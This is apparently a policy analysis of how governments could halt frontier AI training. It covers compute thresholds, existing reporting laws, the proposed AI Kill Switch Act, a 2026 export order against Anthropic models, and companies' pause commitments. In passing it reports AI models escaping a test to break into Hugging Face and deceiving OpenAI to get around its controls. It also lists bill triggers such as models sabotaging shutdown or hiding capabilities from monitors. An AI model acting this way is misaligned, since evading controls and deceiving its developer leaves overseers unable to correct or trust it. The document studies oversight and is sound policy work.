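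Governments could instead try to reduce g by restricting research. Barnett expects that any halt longer than a few months would need some such restrictions, enforced partly through regular interviews with researchers. Relatively few people can advance the frontier, so a secret program that recruited them might attract notice. Barnett and colleagues also consider writing a ban on such research into the instructions that govern AI models' behavior, and they grade its readiness as high. They give only a medium grade to defining which research is forbidden, and the findings on data suggest why that would be hard. A ban on new algorithms would miss much of the progress, but one that included selecting and cleaning text would affect much ordinary software work.

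Even advocates don't much like a research ban, which the draft treaty calls "controversial and normally a bad idea" in a passage that Forethought quotes. A ban would also be much less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves. A mild version might still be useful. At Tadepalli's central estimates, lowering the returns to efficiency research by about 6 percent would be enough to prevent a self-sustaining acceleration in the model. But a government that restricts research while the switch is supposedly unused has already begun part of the halt.

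The remaining option is to act sooner, which Barnett recommends because there may be no clear signal before governments lose the ability to stop AI development. The proposed early measures include tracking chips, keeping their production concentrated and developing ways to monitor them. Barnett says these do not amount to a halt and would cost relatively little today. They would keep the switch usable but would not stop C from falling. Only a halt would slow algorithmic progress, which Barnett rates as almost impossible to reverse.

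All these remedies bring the switch closer to a full pause regime, but not all of them have to start now. A government that already has the authority can lower the computing limit on the day of the decision. Small clusters should be in the chip register from the beginning, because adding them later would require officials to trace thousands of past sales.

### A switch left unused for three or five years

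A government would set the limit when it ordered the halt, so it could allow for the progress made before then. The table shows how low the limit would have to be for a halt to work for two years, if a dangerous system needs 10^27 FLOP today and g stays constant throughout.

| Wait before the halt | g = 2 | g = 3 | g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 10^25 |
| 3 years | 3.1 × 10^25 | 4.1 × 10^24 | 10^22 |
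| 5 years | 7.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 10^20 |

After three years at g = 3, inspectors could still ignore a cluster of 16 H100s, because it would need about 20 years to reach the limit. At g = 10 they would have to monitor such clusters, which would be burdensome but perhaps possible with a good register. A switch built now would therefore probably still work in three years if its operators could lower the limit and nobody had released a dangerous model by then.

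Relying on the limit for five years would be risky. At g = 3, the limit would by then be below the largest decentralized runs that volunteers and startups have already completed. At g = 10, Epoch AI's best guess, a single H100 could reach it in less than three days, and no plausible inspectorate could monitor every chip that powerful. The register, the inspectors and the power to shut down large data centers would still be useful because they could hold back later models that needed more computation, but the first dangerous system might already be running on unmonitored hardware.

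## What existing AI laws already report and allow

A government that ordered a halt tomorrow would start with the reports its laws already require. Officials would want six facts about every large training run: who is training the model, how much computation the run will take, where it is taking place, which chips it uses, what the model can do so far, and whom to call. The table compares five sets of rules with that list. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the 2023 US order is no longer in force.

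| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | China's registration rules | US order of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is training | Yes, above 10^25 FLOP | The company, but not the run | The company, but not the run | Only at public launch | Yes, above 10^26 FLOP |
| Computation | Yes | No | No | Apparently | Capacity of each large cluster |
| Site | If the Commission asks | No | Offices only | Unclear | Yes |
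| Chips | If the Commission asks | No | No | Unclear | Total capacity only |
| Capabilities | Yes | Summaries of risk assessments | Summaries of risk assessments | Mostly tests of forbidden content | Safety test results |
| Whom to call | A representative in the EU | A public contact channel | Three named people | A named person | Not specified |
| When | Within two weeks of knowing | By release | Before development, then every two years | Before launch | Before or during training |

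### The EU can already take a model off its market

Of the laws now in force, the EU AI Act would help most. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 FLOP. *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The second condition matters because a hundred thousand H100s pass 10^25 FLOP in about three days. A developer who counted two weeks from that moment would have used almost 6 × 10^25 FLOP by the time the notice arrived. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission tells developers to estimate total compute before a large run begins, which should move most notices to the start of training.

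Developers must also document the computation, training time and energy they used, and hand this over on request. Guidance from the European Commission adds model evaluations, reports of serious incidents and adequate cybersecurity.

These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026, according to a European Commission notice. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and later, but that enforcement for general-purpose models began on schedule.

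The European Commission can now demand information, get access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Under *Article 93* (European Commission), it can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that refuses can be liable for the same fines.

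The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows evaluators the same access as a company's own employees, including to the model's parameters, source code and hosting infrastructure. In the ordinary procedure for a fine, a provider gets at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings. In an urgent case, the Commission can act before opening proceedings and can keep a model off the market on a *prima facie* finding that the provider broke the AI Act. The regulation entered into force on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

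This is already a standby authority of a sort. On September 11, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

But the authority covers only what companies offer in Europe. If the Commission withdrew a model, its developer could still run it and train its successor in Texas. An urgent order also requires an apparent infringement, so the Commission could not use one against a developer that had followed every rule and still built something alarming. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, according to the text kept by the Emerging Technology Observatory.

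Staffing is another limit. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people just before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, the Chinese business newspaper Yicai reported (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The Commission's AI Office has since sent developers its first formal information requests, on August 24, and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such companies.

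### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and, normally every three months, send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. A report on each new model is due by the day of release. It has to give the languages the model supports and a way to contact the company, but not how much computation the developer used or where.

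California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of a model's parameters or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. The July break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it might not have qualified unless the models had also deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely.

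Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act closely follows California's law, with the same thresholds and nearly the same definition of an incident, but shortens the usual reporting deadline to 72 hours. Negotiators dropped the third-party audits that an earlier version required, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

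New York's main addition is a disclosure statement. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current one. The statement lists the company's names, its head office, its New York offices, its main owners and three people to contact, but not the buildings where its models run. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, which is small for a company with revenue above $500 million. A company that breaks the law's other main duties risks a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

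Federal preemption could end both laws. President Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025, directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome" national standard, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains. The order cannot cancel a state law by itself, but Congress could, and California's law expressly gives way where federal law preempts it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June House draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would do this. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a September Senate draft that would also override state laws, but would let the federal government block unsafe models. Neither had become law by early December. For an off switch,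 the Senate draft looks fairly good, since a federal power to block models is more useful than two sets of state reports. Preemption that put nothing in place of the state laws would leave American officials knowing less than they do now.

### What Washington used to collect

The rules that came closest to covering the six facts lasted about fifteen months. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to require reports from companies that were training or planning to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. These companies had to report on that work, on how they protected the model and on the results of safety tests. The threshold was 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

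The order separately required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second in one data center with fast internal links, or about 100,000 H100s. A cluster that size could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the order's other threshold, in a month. The requirement applied regardless of who trained the models, so a cloud company that only rented out chips had to report its clusters too.

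The Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 to make the reports quarterly and to include work planned for the following six months. It had not finished that rule when Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. A related proposal to make American cloud companies report foreign customers training large models also remained unfinished. Because a new president can revoke an executive order, an off switch that may go unused for years would need a statute.

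### China registers services

China has required registration for longer than any of the others, but mostly to control content. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register before it offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The Cyberspace Administration had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. A 2024 technical standard for the assessment, for example, has companies show that a model refuses at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should not answer.

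According to Chinese lawyers who prepare these applications, the form also covers the computing resources used for training, which would be more than California collects. But developers submit it only once the model is ready to launch. The measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop models without offering them to the public in China, so a laboratory could train a very capable model and use it internally without registering anything.

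Beijing surely knows more than these rules require companies to report. It can question companies informally, and state-owned telecom companies run many of the country's data centers. A foreign government planning a joint halt could not count on seeing any of this extra information.

### What the reports leave out

If officials received the order in January 2027, those in Brussels would have a list of models above 10^25 FLOP and a representative to call for each foreign developer. Officials in Albany would have three names per company, and those in Sacramento would have some quarterly summaries. None of them would have the addresses of the data centers where models were being trained, unless someone had happened to ask. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their data centers, so even a full report on the property either company owns would miss the relevant buildings.

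Legislators wrote the laws this way to make products safer. A regulator deciding whether a model is fit for sale needs test results and has little reason to care where the chips were. That location is the first thing someone would need to know to stop a run.

Reports can also come long after a model is in use. A California developer could finish training a model in the spring, use it internally all summer and publish the first report on it in the fall. There might be a hint of the model in the quarterly summaries, but only if the company had assessed it for catastrophic risk. A well-funded laboratory with no product would not have to send even those summaries, because it would have too little revenue to count as a large developer.

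The reporting thresholds may be too high for a halt. MIRI's draft treaty would cap training at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's reporting threshold and a hundredth of California's and New York's. If a halt needed a limit that low, it would prohibit many runs that no one had been required to report. The European Commission can lower the EU's threshold, but California's Department of Technology can only recommend a change to the state's. Its first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027.

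Since 2024, separate EU energy rules have required data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their address, operator and electricity use each year. With recent chips, 500 kilowatts can run roughly 1,000 H100-equivalents, a hundredth of the size that the American order covered. The reports cover only Europe and don't show whether the machines are AI accelerators or ordinary servers.

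### Amodei's argument against transparency alone

Anthropic supported both state laws, but in June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that such laws are no longer enough. He writes that requiring only transparency made sense in 2023 and 2024 because nobody knew what form the risks would take, and detailed rules would probably have created pointless work while missing the real dangers. He expected disclosure to provide evidence for better-targeted laws later. Amodei thinks this evidence now exists, above all in the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

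Amodei proposes regulating frontier models somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the results were bad enough, but only because of those four risks and with safeguards against political favoritism.

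The essay also describes the earlier measures, including transparency laws and chip export controls, as meant to "preserve optionality" and "tee up a fast reaction in the future". That is close to MIRI's case for building a switch first, which the essay supports only in part. The measures passed, which suggests that preparation is easier to agree on than restriction. But Amodei worries that the binding rules now under discussion are at least a year behind the technology, so preparation did not make the reaction fast enough.

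One reason to be careful with the argument is that Anthropic could presumably afford mandatory testing more easily than a smaller rival could. A more important reason, for a halt, is that the proposal applies to deployment, so a company could still train a dangerous model and keep it in-house. Blocking a release wouldn't have helped in July, when one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was an unreleased prototype. Amodei accepts that stricter measures may become necessary if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, but thinks it is too early to design them. Even the proposed testing needs better reports than most current laws provide, because a government has to know a model exists before it can test it.

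### Small amendments and how they would feel

The most useful change would be to bring back the American reports on clusters, by statute and with a lower threshold. Under the old threshold of 10^20 operations a second, a company with three buildings of 90,000 H100s each would have had nothing to report. At 10^19, the duty would start at about 10,000 H100s. Chip holders should also have to name any large tenants. These changes would fill in the two emptiest rows of the table for the country with most of the chips.

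New York might not need a new law to require more disclosure. The disclosure statement must contain "all the information required by the office" that administers the Act, and that office may consider further reporting requirements by rule. The office could probably add the sites where a company trains its models, the owner of each site and the computation planned for the next six months. A developer might sue, since the Act's list of what the statement must contain is short and mostly about ownership. The EU could similarly add the number of AI accelerators to its annual energy report, although that would cover far fewer chips.

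Contacts are the easiest thing to fix. New York's three contacts are there to answer inquiries, but a halt requires someone who can be reached at night and has the authority to stop a run.

Requiring California's reports at the start of training instead of at release would help too, though it is likely to meet more resistance. A similar bill in 2024, SB 1047, would have required developers to set up safety programs before training began, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. It also required a way to shut models down and made the operators of large clusters check their customers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, then signed SB 53, by the same senator, a year later. SB 1047 had so many provisions that it is hard to know which led to the veto, but SB 53 left out the shutdown duty, the customer checks and the duties before training.

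Companies would experience these amendments as paperwork. While the 2023 order was in force, developers continued to train larger models, and no run had to wait for a reply from the government. This suggests that part of the switch can exist without feeling like a pause, although the order's revocation and the campaign against state laws show that even paperwork meets determined opposition. A notice with a waiting period would feel more like a pause, because on a large cluster a 30-day wait could last longer than the training run itself.

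## Legal power to order a stop

A government that knew about every training run would still need the legal power to stop one. The law has to name the official who gives the order, because a company that gets different instructions from two departments has an excuse to wait. It has to state what event or finding lets the official act, and how strong the evidence must be. It should offer a range of measures between a warning and a total shutdown. It also needs a time limit for the order, a court that can review it, and penalties that cost a developer more than it would gain by carrying on.

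American aviation law gives regulators the power to order a stop. On March 13, 2019, three days after the second fatal crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the aircraft with an emergency order, using authority it had held for decades. The planes stayed grounded for 20 months. The agency had the same authority after the first crash, in October 2018, but let the planes keep flying.

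### The AI Kill Switch Act, clause by clause

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) would give the Secretary of Homeland Security standby authority over deployed AI models. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House on July 23, 2026.

The bill covers only companies that meet both of its size tests, though press accounts have differed on whether one is enough. A "covered technology" is an AI system developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A "covered entity" operates such a system, offers it to others through an online service, and took in at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill therefore excludes a laboratory with no commercial product and a company whose first product came out this year. If a company sells one large model and keeps a newer one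 in-house, the text is unclear on whether the newer one counts. The Secretary would have to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after, and could widen them.

If an hour on an H100 costs $2, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, not far below California's reporting threshold. As chips got cheaper, a $100 million threshold would correspond to more computation, while better algorithms would reduce the computation that a dangerous model needs.

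Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model's inference, end user access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the services that depend on it to an earlier version. That last step matters if a hospital or a power company relies on the model. Voluntary standards on how to shut a model down would be due 180 days after enactment, 90 days later than the rules requiring companies to be able to do it.

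Four kinds of "covered incident" could trigger an order:

- Something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the model down.
- The model does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- The model conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

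The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before determining that an incident had occurred. The bill sets no standard of evidence for that determination. The Secretary would then order the company to take proportionate action. The company would also have to preserve the model's parameters and records, warn users and confirm that it had complied. The department would check compliance, by inspecting the site if necessary.

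A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill does not say when an order ends.

Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. For a company that only just qualifies, $20 million is about 15 times its daily revenue from the model. But the maximum fines for a year total $7.3 billion, and a company that earned more than that from a model, or expected the next one to be worth far more, could pay and carry on. A penalty set as a share of revenue would keep pace better with a company's earnings. The Attorney General could also ask a court to intervene, which would probably deter a large company more than the fines.

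The bill is still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on November 18, wants it passed before this Congress ends, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If it doesn't pass by then, a member will have to reintroduce it in January.

### A trigger that is both too late and too loose

The Secretary can act under this bill only after an incident has "occurred". If a company's own tests showed that its model could help someone build a biological weapon, the Secretary would have to wait until something went wrong outside testing. This is the bill's most serious flaw as an off switch, because an off switch has to work before a catastrophe.

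The loss-of-control trigger requires no minimum harm. AI agents pursue unintended goals in small ways fairly often, so a Secretary who disliked a company could probably find an incident to act on. The requirement that action be proportionate would limit this abuse, but only if a court enforced it quickly.

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as an answer to the break-in at Hugging Face and the hacking abilities that led Commerce to act against Anthropic in June, but the bill might not cover either event. It excludes incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast points out that the break-in began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. A government lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the models had left. The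 June case rested on a demonstration by researchers, and nobody reported any harm. The text on Lieu's website is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, so the drafters probably did not have the break-in in mind.

### What the bill does not reach

None of the four required capacities concerns training. The Secretary could perhaps argue that because an order "may include" those measures, it may include others too, such as stopping work on a successor. But a court would probably expect clearer wording for so large a power. The Secretary also could not stop the whole industry, because each order goes to the company whose model was involved.

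The bill does not mention chips or data centers. A cloud company that sells access to someone else's model might qualify as its operator, but one that only rents out the machines would not. If a developer refused to stop, the bill would not let the Secretary order the company renting it the machines to cut their electricity.

The bill's definitions don't mention nationality, so foreign developers are not exempt, and the Secretary could investigate abroad where other law allows. But an American order would have little practical effect on a company with no staff or assets in the United States. The bill covers companies that offer a model through a hosted service, so a company that only publishes an open-weight model's parameters may not be covered. An order also would not affect copies already downloaded.

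### What Commerce did without such a law

The order against Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, three days after their release. By midnight nobody could use either model, according to the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a license for a particular export. The department had often used such letters to block chip sales to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, which is a strange basis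 for cutting off every foreign national, including those who work at Anthropic.

It is also unclear whether letting someone use a model is an export. A user sends a prompt and gets a reply, but never receives the parameters. Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that legislators thought existing controls didn't cover it. Commerce might argue that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that engineers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with difficulty, but the rules don't treat showing the program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

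Rozenshtein (*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026) was more sympathetic and called the legal framework at least "facially plausible". Information needed to develop controlled hacking tools may itself count as controlled technology, so some of a model's answers might qualify. But the letter named the models, not any particular kind of answer.

The two sides also disagreed about the danger. According to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and a White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort" after hours of begging Anthropic to cooperate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same attack demonstration. Commerce let selected American organizations use Mythos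 5 again on June 26. It lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new filter, and both models were available again on July 1.

No court decided whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 and dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. If the case had continued, it would have been hard to win without showing that the order exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution, because the 2018 act exempts export decisions from most ordinary judicial review.

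| | AI Kill Switch Act | June export order |
|---|---|---|
| Official | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Trigger | An incident that has occurred | A national security risk, as Commerce judged it |
| Evidence | No stated standard | Kept secret |
| Measures | From suspending one account to full shutdown | A license requirement for foreign access |
| Time limit | None | None |
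| Review | Reconsideration, then an appeals court | A lawsuit on narrow grounds |
| Maximum penalty | $20 million a day | Fines, and 20 years in prison for willful violations |

### A licensing system without a licensing law

Ten days before the Anthropic letter, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI that expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing. It set up a voluntary process in which the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers then give the government access to those models 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", a term the order doesn't define. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that courts would have immediately stopped a mandatory version that no statute authorized.

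After June 12, the voluntary process carried an implied threat. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on June 26, and the administration approved a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but declined to publish it. Conner (2026) explains in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know in October which models the framework covered, who could see it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

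This is partly good news for someone who wants an off switch. An improvised order shut down two models in under seven hours, and another company then held back a release without being ordered to. But the informal system controls only who gets a finished model and when. OpenAI could keep training while it waited for approval, and so could everyone else.

### Could emergency powers stretch to a halt?

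The June method could slow a training run if Commerce barred foreign employees from working on the model. The disruption could be severe because many AI researchers are foreign nationals, but a team of citizens and permanent residents could continue the run.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared an emergency over a largely foreign threat block transactions and freeze property in which foreigners have an interest. A president could use it to cut off foreign customers or stop a foreign laboratory from renting American chips. It is poorly suited to stopping an American company from training its own model in its own building. Harvard Law Review considers the act an even weaker basis for the June order than export controls, partly because it protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The Supreme Court has also read the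 act narrowly, ruling in February 2026 that it does not authorize tariffs.

The Defense Production Act applies to domestic companies but is mainly a tool for making them produce things. In February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply its models without restrictions on military use. A president might instead try to use it to stop AI work, by giving the government first claim on the largest clusters and then leaving them idle. The act lets presidents allocate materials and facilities for national defense, but it restricts their control of civilian markets to scarce and critical materials. A judge would surely also ask what the government was using the chips for. The act's power to demand information is more promising, since the 2023 reporting order relied on it. Congress also has to renew the act's main powers periodically, which is a weakness for a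 switch that may go unused for years.

Section 706 of the Communications Act, an older law, comes closer to a literal off switch because it allows the president to close wire communication facilities during a war or a threat of war. Even if a court agreed that this power covered a data center's connections, the chips inside could keep training without them.

### How a court might respond

The usual starting point is the Supreme Court's 1952 steel case. President Truman had seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War to prevent a strike, and the Court ruled against him less than two months later, mainly because Congress had not authorized the seizure. More recently, the Court has required clear authorization from Congress for agency decisions of great economic significance, and a halt on frontier AI would certainly be one. Developers would probably also argue that models and their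 answers are protected speech. That argument seems stronger against a ban on releasing a model than against a limit on a data center's electricity use.

Anthropic's other dispute with the government shows what judges want to see. In February and March the administration labeled the company a supply chain risk and barred defense contractors from doing business with it. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The government's only justification for its three actions was a four-page memorandum, written after two of them. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, exceeded the statute, and denied the company a prior hearing without showing that the matter was urgent. Fortune (2026) reported that the government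 would probably fight the ruling.

A halt ordered after a real disaster, with the evidence on record, would be much easier to defend on urgency and motive, but it would still need a statute. Judges can be slow to block government action while a case is pending. In a parallel case in April, a court declined to suspend the supply chain label immediately, citing the military's needs "during an active military conflict", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Lin's final ruling came six months after the first of the government's actions. Officials planning an improvised halt could not know whether it would last that long or a judge would suspend it within a week.

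### What can be improvised, and what a standby power adds

A president could probably improvise a halt of a few weeks at the large American AI companies, because most would rather comply than fight the government after a disaster. Congress could use those weeks to pass a law. It passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the September 11 attacks. But this would work only if the disaster were visible enough to make Congress act, and the law might be as hard to narrow as the Patriot Act was.

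Improvisation looks much weaker without a disaster. Suppose a government evaluator found that an unfinished model was close to designing its own successor. Nobody would have been hurt, the evidence might be classified, and the developer would have strong reason to sue. A standby authority would be most useful then, provided it could be triggered by a credible danger as well as a past incident. Delivering the order took hours in June, so the authority would save little time there, but officials would not have to find a legal theory first, and the order would be more likely to survive in court.

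A published trigger would also make it easier to believe that safety motivated an order. The June letter singled out one company that the administration was already fighting, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* observed that it was hard to tell whether the motive was safety or dislike. With agreed thresholds, Anthropic's finding that weaker models could do the same thing would have been a reason either to withhold the order or to apply it to all of them.

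The law has to include the restraints before anyone uses it, because an official who improvises has no reason to add them. The Center for American Progress proposes a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to courts and possibly a congressional override. An expiry date is barely a limit if the same official can extend it. Presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979. If an order lapsed after 60 days unless Congress voted to continue it, the president could not use it to restrict a company indefinitely, but a divided Congress could end a necessary halt by doing nothing. A longer first period, perhaps six months, would reduce that risk and leave time to install the first workload checks.

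A statute for an off switch would need three powers that the AI Kill Switch Act lacks: to stop training above a compute threshold, to give orders to data center owners as well as developers, and to act against several companies at once. Drafting them might take weeks, but the existing bill, which is much narrower, has been in committee for more than four months.

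## Company promises to stop as a substitute for state power

A company can stop its own training run in an afternoon, without waiting for Congress. Several developers have promised to do so under stated conditions. If those promises were reliable, governments could put off building much of their own power to order a halt.

### How an if-then commitment works

In an if-then commitment, a developer names a dangerous capability, tests its models for it, states which safeguards a model with that capability needs, and promises to pause if those safeguards aren't ready. One of Anthropic's thresholds, for example, is a model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon capable of catastrophe. The safeguards include filters that block dangerous answers and better protection against theft of the model. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out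 that Claude Opus 4 had crossed an earlier version of this threshold, so it switched on the safeguards before releasing the model. Because they were ready in time, Anthropic did not have to pause.

Developers have to test often enough that no model passes a threshold unnoticed. Anthropic at first planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) or every three months, with a safety margin equal to a further sixfold increase. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company lengthened the interval to six months in October 2024. It also dropped the fixed margin, because it thought the science of testing was too immature to support a specific figure.

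In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed extending the pause to rivals. When one developer's model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, the others would hear about it and pause similar work until they had adequate precautions. Public pressure, an agreement, a shared auditor or a law could get developers to comply. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies instead made individual pledges to halt, and each would set its own thresholds.

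### What the companies promise now

Even the clearest promise, which Anthropic made in 2023, had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces how that exception grew. At first Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection.

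On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It also thought the old policy discouraged it from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could be very expensive. Under the July 2026 version, still listed as current on December 2 (Anthropic, 2026), the company promises delays only in certain competitive situations, and only for models that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams.

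| Anthropic's position | Rivals' safeguards | Promised delay |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly ahead | Any | Until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or loses its lead |
| Not clearly ahead | All strong | Until its own safeguards are as good |
| Not clearly ahead | Weak or unknown at one or more rivals | None, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

The last row describes a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is when outsiders would most want someone to stop. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would pause under the old policy, and on balance they prefer an honest statement to a promise the company would not keep. That seems right as a judgment of Anthropic's candor, but the statement is also evidence that a government needs an off switch.

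OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires safeguards before release for models with "High" capability, and also during development for models with "Critical" capability. OpenAI had not yet specified the Critical safeguards, and it promised to halt further development of any Critical model until it had. But the same version added an exception allowing OpenAI to lower its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To use the exception, OpenAI must announce the change, judge that the overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and remain more protective than the other developer.

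Google DeepMind promised less from the start. In May 2024 it said that if safeguards were late, it would either put development or deployment on hold or take other measures, such as more precise tests. In February 2025 it added that its adoption of the protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulation, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

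### Anthropic says it has met a threshold

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found the statement in an amended stock market filing and could find no separate announcement.

Anthropic considers the threshold met if it sees AI double the pace of AI progress or expects that to happen. In the policy's example, developers normally triple both computing power and algorithmic efficiency in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two such years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

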